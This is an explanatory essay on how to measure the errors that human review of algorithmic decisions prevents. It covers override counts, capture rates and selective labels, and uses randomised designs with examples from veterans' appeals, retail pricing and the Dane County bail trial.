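# Estimating how many algorithmic errors human review actually prevents

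## What it means for a review to prevent an error

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a person checks what a computer system has decided or recommended about a case and can change it before it takes effect. Judges check scores that predict whether a defendant will return to court, job-centre clerks check categories that determine how much help an unemployed person gets, and police officers check face-recognition matches. The system's decision or recommendation, before anyone acts on it, is the *algorithm's output*. If the reviewer makes a final decision that differs from this output, that is an *override*.

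The usual reason for human review is to stop wrong decisions. Few institutions can say how many it stops, and better record-keeping would only partly help, because the number is *counterfactual*. Estimating it means comparing what happened under review with what would have happened to the same cases if the algorithm's output had stood, and no one can observe both.

### Why institutions rely on reviewers

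The law often requires human review. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions made "solely" by automated means, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that involve no human. Fourteen stress that officials must keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the word precisely.

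These policies are meant to combine an algorithm's accuracy and consistency with a person's ability to catch its mistakes. Green found that the policies rarely cite evidence that people can catch them, and concluded from research on people working with algorithms that they mostly cannot. People follow bad advice, discount good advice, and tend to make decisions worse when they override the algorithm. Green also argues that promising a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm it should not use. But Green's own evidence includes at least one exception, a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. The effect of review therefore seems to vary from place to place, so it has to be measured.

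More recent writing defines good oversight by its results. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, counts oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Both definitions imply a comparison with the same system running without review.

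### Why the number of overrides is not the answer

An institution looking for a figure will probably find the override count first, because software can log it automatically. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists both "override frequency" and "error detection rate" as examples of performance indicators for oversight. On its own, however, the override count provides almost no information about errors.

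Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support, and clerks could refuse its result. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, cites early statistics showing that clerks did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. The rate may have been low for reasons other than the algorithm's accuracy. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors. According to the EDPS briefing, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

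A high override rate is also hard to interpret, because when a human overrides an algorithm, either of them may be wrong. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a first hearing chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", which releases the arrested person without a deposit. In a random subset of hearings, the judge saw a recommendation computed from a risk score and went against it about a quarter of the time. In the other hearings, 30% of the judge's decisions differed from what the algorithm would have recommended.

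### The four results of a review

Judging whether an output is wrong requires a *reference standard*, meaning whatever counts as the right answer for the case, such as a later outcome, an expert panel's verdict, or a legal ruling. Assuming the right answer is known, a review of a yes-or-no decision can end in four ways. If the output was wrong, the reviewer either changes it (a *caught error*) or lets it stand (a *missed error*). If the output was right, the reviewer either changes it to a wrong decision (an *introduced error*) or leaves it alone, which is what happens most of the time with a useful algorithm.

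Take an invented example. An algorithm makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 320 of them wrong. Reviewers look at all 10,000 and override 300.

| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer lets it stand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output wrong | 200 caught errors | 120 missed errors | 320 |
| Output right | 100 introduced errors | 9,580 left alone | 9,680 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Reviewers missed 120 errors and introduced 100, leaving 220 wrong decisions after review. Without review, there would have been 320.

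The table gives two measures. The *capture rate* is caught errors divided by all the algorithm's errors (200 / 320, or 62.5%). *Net errors prevented* is caught errors minus introduced errors (200 − 100 = 100), which equals the drop in wrong decisions from 320 to 220. Reporting all 300 overrides as errors prevented would overstate the net figure by a factor of three. The override count alone does not determine whether review reduced or increased errors. The same 300 overrides could have left anywhere from 20 wrong decisions, if every one caught an error, to 620, if every one introduced an error.

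The two measures also need different data. The net figure requires only two totals, the errors with review and the errors without, and in principle one can estimate each from a different group of similar cases. The capture rate requires a count of the missed errors, because its denominator includes them. The example assumes there are 120, but in practice this is the hardest cell of the table to fill because nobody flagged those cases.

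A capture rate doesn't count the right outputs that reviewers wrongly change (the bottom row), so a reviewer who overrode every output would have a capture rate of 100%. The reviewers in the example wrongly changed only about 1% of the right outputs, but those changes offset half of the errors they caught because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by thirty to one. At about 2%, there would be no net benefit.

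Real reviewers can lean that way. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed pairs of face photographs to 801 untrained volunteers. Some pairs showed different people whom commercial face-recognition software would have declared a match. At the strictest of three security settings, where the faces were most alike, the volunteers spotted about 80% of these false matches. They recognised only 67% of the genuine matches, counting "I am not sure" as a failure to recognise. These rates can't be assumed to hold in a police station or an airport, because the volunteers never saw the software's verdict, the researchers had picked difficult pairs, and each volunteer got nine pairs of different people and only three of the same person, which may have nudged them towards "different". Still, an institution that measured only the 80% would think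 its safeguard was excellent and miss how often its reviewers failed to recognise genuine matches.

Seeing the algorithm's verdict can sway the reviewer. The EDPS briefing describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. This deference is usually called automation bias, and it makes reviewers miss errors they might otherwise have caught.

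Some reviews do not fit the table. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes recording caught, missed and introduced errors when people check what software has read from invoices and bank statements, and adds a category for unresolved cases that the reviewer escalates. With three or more possible answers, as in the Polish job centres, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another, which counts as an override but prevents no error. The net figure is limited because it treats every error as equally bad.

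### What would have happened otherwise

Statisticians' standard term for what would happen in a case under each decision the institution could make is *potential outcomes*. An arrested person might have two: what they would do if released on a signature bond, and what they would do if the judge set cash bail. Only the outcome under the judge's actual decision ever occurs.

Ben-Michael and colleagues define right and wrong decisions by the first entry alone, which is what the person would do if released on a signature bond. If the person would have returned to court and committed no crime, cash bail was a *false positive*. If the person would have absconded or offended, the signature bond was a *false negative*. The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplification. It counts cash bail as right for people who would offend whatever the judge ordered, though it is not obvious that bail was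 right when it changed nothing. A definition that uses both entries would handle these cases properly, but estimating errors under it takes stronger assumptions.

We may also not know what the *decision* would have been. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that people and algorithms differ sharply here. We can rerun an algorithm on last year's cases and see its answers, but a loan officer who decided with the algorithm's help cannot go back and decide the same application without it.

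People often confuse two comparisons, one of which is much easier to make. Comparing the algorithm alone with the algorithm plus a reviewer gives the value of *review*. This is the easier one, because the decision without review is just the algorithm's output, which any decent log will contain. Comparing a person alone with the same person plus the algorithm gives the value of *advice*, and requires an unaided human judgement that nobody made.

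The two values can have opposite signs. In the invented example, the algorithm alone makes 320 errors in 10,000 cases and the algorithm with its reviewers makes 220, so review prevents 100 errors. Suppose the staff would have made 500 errors in the same cases without the algorithm. The advice then prevents 280 errors. If the staff would have made only 180 errors, the advice adds 40, although review still prevents 100.

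Experiments show something like this split. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes a 2019 laboratory study by Green and Chen. Participants who received an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who did not, but their departures from the recommendations left them significantly less accurate than the algorithm. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports a similar pattern in face matching. None of the earlier studies it covers found that people with AI help were more accurate than the AI alone.

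In Dane County, by contrast, showing the judge the recommendation made no significant difference to the rate of wrong decisions. But following the recommendation mechanically would have produced more wrong decisions than the judge made after seeing it, at least when the researchers judged decisions by missed court dates or by new violent crime. A study of advice that reported "no benefit from combining human and algorithm" would not have shown that the judge's review did some good.

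The relevant comparison depends on what an agency is deciding. An agency considering whether to buy an algorithm needs to know the value of advice. If it already uses the algorithm and wants to know what its reviewers achieve, it needs to know the value of review, which is also what a claim that review "prevents errors" describes.

### Decisions that hide their own results

Even when the algorithm's output is on file, someone still has to find out whether it was wrong, and the decision itself can prevent that. If a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe whether that defendant would have failed to return to court after being released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. *Selective labels* arise when a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome needed to judge it. The cases with visible outcomes are then not a random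 sample of all cases.

In bail hearings, an override can be checked against what happened only when the judge was more lenient than the algorithm. Of the 948 Dane County hearings where the judge saw the recommendation, the judge gave a signature bond in 162 where the algorithm favoured cash bail. The person's later behaviour shows whether each of those overrides caught an error or introduced one. In another 70 hearings, the judge imposed cash bail when the algorithm recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how those 70 people would have behaved on a signature bond, so nobody can tell which of the overrides were mistakes. The same problem applies to the 173 hearings where judge and algorithm agreed on cash bail, any of which might be a missed error. These two groups make up about a quarter of the 948 hearings.

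D'Amour encountered the same asymmetry while advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether the AI system or the loan officers had been right when the system was stricter, but there were no records when it was more lenient, because the officers had refused those loans. Estimating the missing outcomes from similar applicants is risky because an officer may have refused someone for a reason that wasn't recorded.

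Researchers have several ways to work around these gaps, and their advocates disagree about which gaps matter most. The most direct is to randomise review, sending some cases to a reviewer and letting the algorithm's output take effect in the others, then comparing the errors in the two groups. Where no one will allow an algorithm to act alone, a person can still decide every case while researchers randomise whether that person sees the algorithm's advice, as in Dane County. A third method has people and the algorithm read the same cases separately, with experts settling the disagreements. Other researchers prefer to wait for the actual outcome, such as a repaid loan or a missed court date. Institutions that already store outputs, overrides and later corrections can analyse those logs without running an experiment. And where cases are assigned to reviewers roughly at random, comparing reviewers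 who override often with those who rarely do can substitute for an experiment.

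## The case for randomising which cases get human review

Many institutions send some cases to a reviewer and let the algorithm decide the rest. Comparing the error rates of the two groups is usually misleading because someone chose which cases to send. A benefits agency that refers its most complicated claims may find more errors among the reviewed claims than among the others, even if its reviewers fix half the errors they see. An analyst can adjust for anything the agency recorded about each claim, such as its size or type, but not for a clerk's unrecorded feeling that a file looked odd.

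Experimentalists would choose the cases for human review by lottery. Because a lottery ignores everything about a case, the reviewed and unreviewed groups will, with enough cases, have about the same share of complicated claims, odd files and wrong outputs, whether or not anyone recorded those features. Any difference in the results then comes from either review or luck, and statisticians can calculate how big a difference luck is likely to produce. Methods that rely on existing records have to assume that the records cover every relevant difference between the two groups, and researchers can't check that assumption from the records alone.

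### How to run the lottery

The institution first has to decide whether to randomise cases, reviewers or whole days. Randomising individual cases gives the most precise estimate because it provides the most units, but it works badly when the treatment of one case affects another. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, faced this problem at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where an algorithm sets discounts and managers can override them. If the price of a pair of boots rises, shoppers may buy a similar pair instead, so the researchers grouped about 125,000 product-and-country combinations into 5,593 clusters and randomised the clusters.

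Randomising by reviewer makes sense when the review changes how a person works in general. In *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017), the health department for Seattle and King County randomly assigned half its food safety inspectors to a programme in which inspectors checked each other's work. Randomising by day suits an office that cannot switch review on and off from case to case.

The random draw should take place after the algorithm has fixed its output and before anyone has seen the case. If staff see the case first, they can send the ones that worry them to a reviewer, which brings back the selection bias that randomising was meant to remove. Review also has to finish before the decision takes effect if it is to prevent errors.

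The person who later judges whether a decision was right should not know whether a reviewer saw it, because an expert who knows that a colleague has already checked a file may judge it more leniently. This knowledge matters less when the outcome can be measured directly, such as a missed loan payment or a shop's takings.

Reviewers won't reach every case the lottery sends them, but the analyst should still count the unreached cases in the reviewed group. Reviewers probably skip the longest files, so dropping the unreached cases would leave that group with fewer long files than the other. Medical researchers call this rule *intention-to-treat* analysis. It measures the effect of sending a case to review, which is smaller than the effect of reviewing it. Suppose reviewers reach 80% of their cases and the error rate in the whole group falls by 0.8 percentage points. The fall among the cases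 they reached is 0.8 points divided by 80%, or one point, as long as being selected for review had no effect on the cases they didn't reach.

### What the error rates show

Suppose a lottery sends half of the 10,000 decisions in the invented example to reviewers. If chance splits the cases evenly, the 5,000 unreviewed cases contain 160 wrong decisions (3.2%) and the 5,000 reviewed cases contain 110 (2.2%). The difference of one percentage point gives the net figure of 100 errors per 10,000 cases. The split is rarely so even, and a real trial of this size could easily put the figure anywhere from about 40 to 160.

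The two error rates do not reveal the capture rate. Three very different teams of reviewers could each bring the algorithm's 320 errors down to 220:

| Reviewers | Caught | Missed | Introduced | Errors left | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 200 | 120 | 100 | 220 | 62.5% |
| Reluctant to override | 110 | 210 | 10 | 220 | 34% |
| Quick to override | 310 | 10 | 210 | 220 | 97% |

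To tell these teams apart, the institution needs the correct answer in every reviewed case and the algorithm's output before review.

Randomising which cases get human review is most useful when nobody can look at a case and work out what the other decision would have led to. A retailer, for example, can't inspect a discount and see the profit it would have made at a different price. In other cases, experts can establish the right answer whatever the decision was, as when they judge whether two photographs show the same person. If the algorithm's output and the right answer are both on file, anyone can then count how many errors the algorithm would have made in the reviewed cases, without an unreviewed group for comparison.

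The lottery can also be limited to overrides, which involves fewer cases. Reviewers look at every case, but chance decides whether each override takes effect. In the example, reviewers make 300 overrides, of which 200 catch errors and 100 introduce them. If a coin toss blocks half, the 150 that take effect leave about 50 wrong decisions, and the 150 blocked ones leave about 100. The difference is 50 errors per 150 overrides, or 100 across all 300, which is the same net figure as before. The other 9,700 cases can be left out because review changes nothing when the reviewer agrees with the algorithm, so they would only add noise to the comparison. This method still doesn't count the errors that reviewers miss. It also requires the institution to ignore reviewers who have just said that a decision is wrong, which is harder to defend than leaving the case unreviewed.

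### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, an American agency, selected cases for review at random for years, though it didn't intend this as an experiment. The Board hears appeals from veterans whose benefit claims the Department of Veterans Affairs has denied. Veterans can appeal the Board's decisions to a separate court, which can reverse a decision or send it back to be redone (a *remand*). Because human judges and their staff wrote the Board's drafts, this example illustrates the design but is not evidence about how well people check algorithms.

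*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analyses nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases from 2003 to 2016. The Board picked 5 to 10% of draft opinions at random for "quality review" by a team of full-time staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum, and the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme's stated goals were to measure accuracy and reduce remands.

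It had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. The researchers describe their estimates as precise, so the result isn't just due to a sample too small to show a benefit.

They attribute this to a conflict between the programme's two goals. Every error the attorneys flagged lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress. That rate stayed between 91 and 95% for over a decade, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). At the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Symposium on Federal Agency Adjudication* (2020), Daniel Ho said that the attorneys' standard had drifted away from the one an appeals court would apply.

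Ho and David Marcus quantify the gap in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article published by SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute. In the same decisions, the attorneys flagged inadequate reasoning one-sixth as often as the court found it. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court reversed or remanded three-quarters of them. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all the passed decisions were wrong, but it suggests the attorneys were letting through a lot of what the court considered error.

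The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme again a few years later. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, told Congress that the attorneys looked only for errors the Board considered "undebatable". Most of the team, as well as its chief, had to agree before anyone sent a judge a memorandum. The judge could ignore it, and the Board did not track whether judges corrected the errors before decisions went out. In fiscal year 2022 the attorneys found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they sampled under the newer of two appeals procedures, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Over fiscal years 2019 to 2022, the court remanded, at least in part, more than 80% of the Board decisions that reached it.

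In their defence, Board officials told GAO that most remands concern whether the Board explained its reasons adequately, and that this standard is subjective enough to give the court broad discretion. If they are right, the court's verdict is a poor reference standard, and the attorneys might have prevented errors that remands don't measure. However, reducing remands was one of the programme's goals.

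The Board has since started asking judges to state, within ten days of a memorandum, whether they will correct the error. According to GAO, officials report high compliance. The judges' answers should help show whether the memoranda change decisions, but another comparison like the one Ho and colleagues made would be needed to find out whether those changes prevent remands.

A comparison between drafts can also miss benefits that reach both groups. By 2023 the attorneys were sending all judges a monthly digest of the errors they had found, which could improve drafts that nobody reviewed. The possibility of review can also change behaviour. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied tennis officials whose calls a camera system could overturn. For balls landing within 20 mm of the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage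 points and the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. A lottery that chose which calls to check would not have detected this, because the officials didn't know in advance which calls the system would review. The problem should be smaller when software makes the first decision, since the possibility of review doesn't change an algorithm's output. It could return if developers retrain the algorithm on the reviewers' corrections.

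### Trials with real algorithms

Companies have run experiments that randomly assign cases to people or algorithms, though not all of them measure the value of review. *Rise of the Machines*, a paper in *Management Science*, reports one such experiment in car lending. Algorithmic underwriting, in which software assesses the loan, produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex ones, human performance fell sharply while the software's stayed fairly stable.

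That result should worry any lender that sends its hard cases to a person. But the experiment compared two ways of underwriting a loan, not an algorithm with and without a reviewer. Someone who is bad at assessing complex loans from scratch might still notice when software makes an obvious mistake on one.

An experiment at an American car-parts retailer measured the value of human review. The retailer had a tool that flagged slow-selling products for removal from its stores. Its merchants, the head-office buyers who decide what the stores stock, could overrule the tool, and did so more than half the time. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the company followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, for 12 months and across more than 30,000 products.

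Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. The overrides lowered profitability on mature and declining products, which made up most of the range, but raised it by more than 23% on products new to the market. The researchers' explanation is that a new part has no sales history for the tool to learn from, while merchants can ask suppliers how it is selling.

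Because the company measured profit, nobody had to decide whether any particular override was a mistake. But nobody can work out from the 5.77% figure how many errors were prevented or introduced, because a few expensive mistakes could outweigh many small successes.

In experiments at Zalando, whether managers' overrides looked good or bad depended on whether they were judged by revenue or profit. For 15 days, Huelden and colleagues, three of whom work for the company, blocked overrides that a forecast had ranked in the bottom half for quality. This raised profits but cut revenue on those products by 60%, because the managers had been offering discounts that sold a lot of clothes at a poor margin.

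A larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. This time, blocking had no significant effect on profit. When the researchers split the overrides by predicted quality, blocking the half predicted to be better reduced profits. Blocking the other half seemed to raise them, but that result was not statistically significant.

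### When a trial finds no effect

The Board of Veterans' Appeals may have run a bad programme, and its failure is no reason to give up on human review. A trial measures the effect of one review process, with its particular reviewers, rules and workload, and reviewers may have more time per case during the trial than afterwards. But an institution that claims its review prevents errors is making a claim about that process, so it should know if the process does nothing, even if a better one would work.

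A null result is also more useful when the institution has recorded each step between the random draw and the outcome. The Board's attorneys could have failed because they missed errors, because judges ignored their memoranda, or because the corrections made no difference to the court. The comparison with the court's findings suggests that missed errors were a large part of the problem. It is hard to say how much judges ignoring the memoranda contributed, because records on corrections are missing.

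The Zalando and car-parts experiments suggest that an institution that finds no average effect should also check whether review helps with some kinds of case and hurts with others, because good and bad overrides can cancel out. It should choose the categories before looking at the results, because with enough categories some will show an effect by chance.

Other forms of review have done better in randomised tests. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) cites the Seattle food-inspection trial as evidence that peer review can improve both accuracy and consistency. Those inspectors visited restaurants together and compared their judgements, whereas the Board's attorneys checked drafts near the end of the process. The two programmes differ in too many ways to tell which feature explains the better result. An institution that suspects its review is badly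 designed can test this by adding a third group to the lottery, so that some cases get no review, some the current process and some the proposed replacement.

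## The case for randomising the algorithm's advice instead

A court can't randomise review if the law requires a judge to decide every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues designed an experiment for this situation that randomises only whether the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation. The researchers compute the recommendation for every case, so they also know what the algorithm would have decided in cases where the judge didn't see its recommendation.

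The experiment measures the value of advice directly, by comparing the judge's decisions with and without the recommendation. The value of review is harder to estimate, because that requires comparing the judge with the algorithm alone, and the algorithm never decides a case by itself in this experiment. Researchers have to work it out from the cases where judge and algorithm disagreed, and they usually get a range instead of a single figure.

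### How the Dane County trial worked

The Dane County bail trial tested the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses nine factors, covering age and criminal history, to score the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond.

The trial described in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff brought a printout of the scores and recommendation to the hearing if the case number was even, and the software blocked them from printing one if it was odd. A clerk assigned the number when prosecutors filed charges, and no official could think of a way to manipulate it. One court commissioner, Jason Hanson, acted as the judge in the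 overwhelming majority of hearings.

Hanson liked the tool and believed it improved his decisions. When the researchers asked, he said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crimes or time in jail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
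| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Judge chose a signature bond, algorithm cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge chose cash bail, algorithm a signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with the algorithm by about 5.6 percentage points, but 705 people in each group got a signature bond. The advice therefore seems to have affected who got cash bail more than how often the judge imposed it.

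### Measuring the change in errors without knowing the errors

Because of selective labels, the court can count the judge's mistaken releases (false negatives) but not the needless cash bail orders (false positives). It therefore can't calculate the judge's error rate either with or without the recommendation, but it can calculate the difference between the two rates.

Suppose a trial has 1,000 hearings in each group, with these invented results:

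| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, stayed out of trouble | 600 | 630 |
| Signature bond, offended | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 230 |

The table shows that false negatives fell from 150 to 140. For the false positives, let *G* be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. *G* is unknown, but random assignment should make it the same in both groups, apart from chance variation.

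Each of those *G* people got either a signature bond, which was right, or cash bail, which was a false positive. The judge therefore made *G* − 600 false positives without the recommendation and *G* − 630 with it. Subtracting one from the other gives

(*G* − 630) − (*G* − 600) = −30.

The unknown *G* cancels out. Every extra correct release means one fewer person wrongly given cash bail, so the recommendation prevented 30 false positives as well as 10 false negatives, 40 errors in all.

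The two totals remain unknown. *G* could be anything from 630, the number who demonstrably behaved in one group, to 850, which is everyone except the 150 who demonstrably offended in the other. The judge without the recommendation could have made anywhere from 180 to 400 errors. With the recommendation, the total is always 40 lower. Statisticians would say that the data *identify* the difference but not the rates. (The version of the paper published in *PNAS* in 2025 prints one line of this derivation with a sign reversed, but the final formula is correct.)

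An institution may consider one kind of error worse than the other. If a court thinks one needless cash bail is twice as harmful as one mistaken release, it can count each false positive twice. The improvement in the example then becomes 10 + (2 × 30), or 70.

The main advantage of this method is that it requires no assumptions about how the judge decides. Hanson might have reacted to an arrested person's manner in court, or to something a lawyer said, and no record would show it. Such influences don't bias the comparison, however strong they are, because random assignment makes cases with and without the advice similar on average, even in ways nobody recorded.

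In Dane County, the recommendation didn't significantly change the judge's overall error rate. Nor did it significantly change the false positives or false negatives for any of the three kinds of misconduct the researchers considered. They describe these estimates as relatively precise. They also analysed recommendations for cash bail and for a signature bond separately, and found no sign that seeing the recommendation helped the judge make better decisions about when to depart from it.

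These figures come from interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. The printout changed decisions modestly. For example, among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the printout and 58% when he did not. But 28% of the printout group were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% of the other group, and the groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates, violent crime or days in jail either.

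The county ended the randomisation before it knew the results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the scores for all eligible defendants from January 2020.

The final results compare what defendants did, not how many errors the judge made. If advice led a judge to spare 50 harmless people from cash bail, it would prevent 50 errors without changing the crime rate. The final summary also contains no estimate for the algorithm alone, so the only published evidence from this trial on the value of review still comes from the interim data.

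### How the algorithm would have done alone

The comparison between the judge and the algorithm starts with the 948 hearings where the judge saw the recommendation. The 716 in which the two agreed do not affect the comparison, because they add the same number of errors to each side.

In 162 hearings the judge granted a signature bond against the algorithm's advice. The paper doesn't report how many of those people stayed out of trouble, but suppose 110 did and 52 did not. The judge would then have caught 110 errors and introduced 52, for a net gain of 58.

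That leaves the 70 people to whom the judge gave cash bail when the algorithm recommended a signature bond. If all 70 would have offended, the judge caught 70 more errors, and the net figure rises to 128. If none would have, the judge introduced 70 errors, and the net figure falls to −12. The true figure must lie between these *bounds*, the highest and lowest values the data allow.

The same invented split shows why the comparison can come out differently for the two kinds of error. The algorithm alone would have made between 40 and 110 more false positives than the judge, so the judge is certainly better on that measure. The algorithm could have made anywhere from 52 fewer false negatives than the judge to 18 more, so we can't tell which of them is better at avoiding those.

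The gap between the bounds depends on how often the judge was stricter than the algorithm. If both kinds of error count equally, the gap is twice the share of such cases. In Dane County that share was 7.4%, so the bounds on the difference in error rates are at most about 15 percentage points apart. Cases where the judge was more lenient don't widen the gap, because the court sees how those people behave.

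The gap would be a much bigger problem in an agency whose reviewers mostly make decisions stricter. If they blocked 20% of cases that the algorithm would have let through, and nobody learned what the blocked people would have done, the bounds would be up to 40 points apart. A bigger trial wouldn't narrow the gap, because the same share of outcomes would be missing.

Randomising the advice can narrow the bounds somewhat. People for whom the algorithm recommended a signature bond should be equally risky in both groups, so if the judge released more people of a certain type in one group, researchers can use their behaviour to learn about the other. This probably added little to the estimate of review in Dane County. The judge released 89% of the people the algorithm would have released when he saw its recommendation and 85% when he didn't, so the group where he saw it was already more informative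 overall.

An institution can therefore calculate bounds on the value of review without an experiment, as long as it records the algorithm's output, the final decision and any outcome that becomes visible. The experiment is needed to measure the value of advice, but it only narrows the bounds on the value of review, and sometimes not by much.

Researchers who want a single number rather than a range have to assume more. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports only a range when the human decision-maker may have seen things that the records omit. Its method gives an exact answer only if the recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing and every kind of case had some chance of producing a visible outcome. The second condition fails if, for example, a judge never releases people charged with a certain offence.

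### The judge against the algorithm

In Dane County, the algorithm alone would have made significantly more false positives than the judge. It was harsher, and would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved without it. The differences in false negatives were mostly not significant. The pattern was strongest for non-white arrestees, for whom the algorithm would also have made significantly more errors in total when the outcome measured was new crime.

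Whether the judge was better overall depends on how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a mistaken release. Let *w* be the weight on a false positive, with a false negative counting as one. In the invented split, the worst case for the judge is that all 70 people with unknown outcomes would have behaved. The judge then avoids a net 110 − 70 = 40 false positives but adds 52 false negatives, and is still better overall if 40*w* is more than 52, or *w* is above 1.3.

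Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the equivalent test on the real data, allowing for chance. These are the weights at which they could conclude that the judge was better than the algorithm:

| Type of misconduct | Share of all cases | Judge preferred when *w* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 18% | 1.63 |
| New crime | 25% | 1.78 |
| New violent crime | 5% | 0.35 |

A court that cares mainly about violent crime should prefer the judge even if it considers needless cash bail only about a third as bad as releasing someone who turns violent. This low threshold makes sense because violence was rare. Almost everyone given cash bail to prevent it would have committed no violent crime, so a harsher algorithm mostly adds false positives. For missed court dates and new crime, the data favour the judge only if the court considers needless bail clearly the worse error. Below these thresholds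 the result was inconclusive. The researchers tried weights for needless bail from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favoured the algorithm.

The thresholds in the table are for the judge deciding *without* the recommendation, so strictly they do not measure review. The researchers report similar results for the judge who saw the recommendation, although the evidence was inconclusive for white and for male arrestees when the outcome was missed court dates or new crime.

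The 2024 version of the paper also contains an inconsistency. In its introduction, Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the algorithm alone made significantly more errors in total on both missed court dates and violent crime. But a threshold of 1.63 means the test on missed court dates was inconclusive when both kinds of error counted equally, so only the violent-crime result looks secure on a plain count of errors. A study that compared bail judges with one another reached the opposite conclusion about whether judges improve on an algorithm.

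Because nobody has to act on the algorithm's output, the same hearings can test an algorithm that the court never used. The researchers gave the language model Llama 3 the same facts about each person and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too was harsher than the judge and made more false positives. Newer models have long since overtaken Llama 3, so this result is little evidence about them, but anyone with access to the data could repeat the test with a current model.

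They also looked for kinds of case where the judge should follow the tool, and where review could therefore stop. They found only a few, in which the person had a warning flag for violence and fairly high scores for the other two risks. Following the tool in those cases would have lowered the error rate by 0.4 percentage points under the most pessimistic assumption about the missing outcomes.

### Where the assumptions might fail

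The method depends on three assumptions. Who sees the advice must be random, the advice must affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, and the advice in one case must not affect decisions in others. Assigning the advice by even or odd case number satisfies the first assumption, but the other two are less certain.

An arrested person might behave differently after hearing that a computer rated them high-risk. The researchers assume this doesn't happen, and call the trial "single-blinded", meaning the person doesn't know whether the judge received a recommendation. But Greiner and colleagues, who watched the hearings, report that Hanson usually mentioned the printout when announcing his decision. If he forgot, a staff member often brought it up.

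The printout could also have affected people through officials other than the judge. MDRC (2023), a research organisation that studied the county's pretrial services, notes that caseworkers had access to the scores in the same randomly chosen half of cases. The tool also recommended how closely to supervise people after release, but the analysis includes no release condition except bail.

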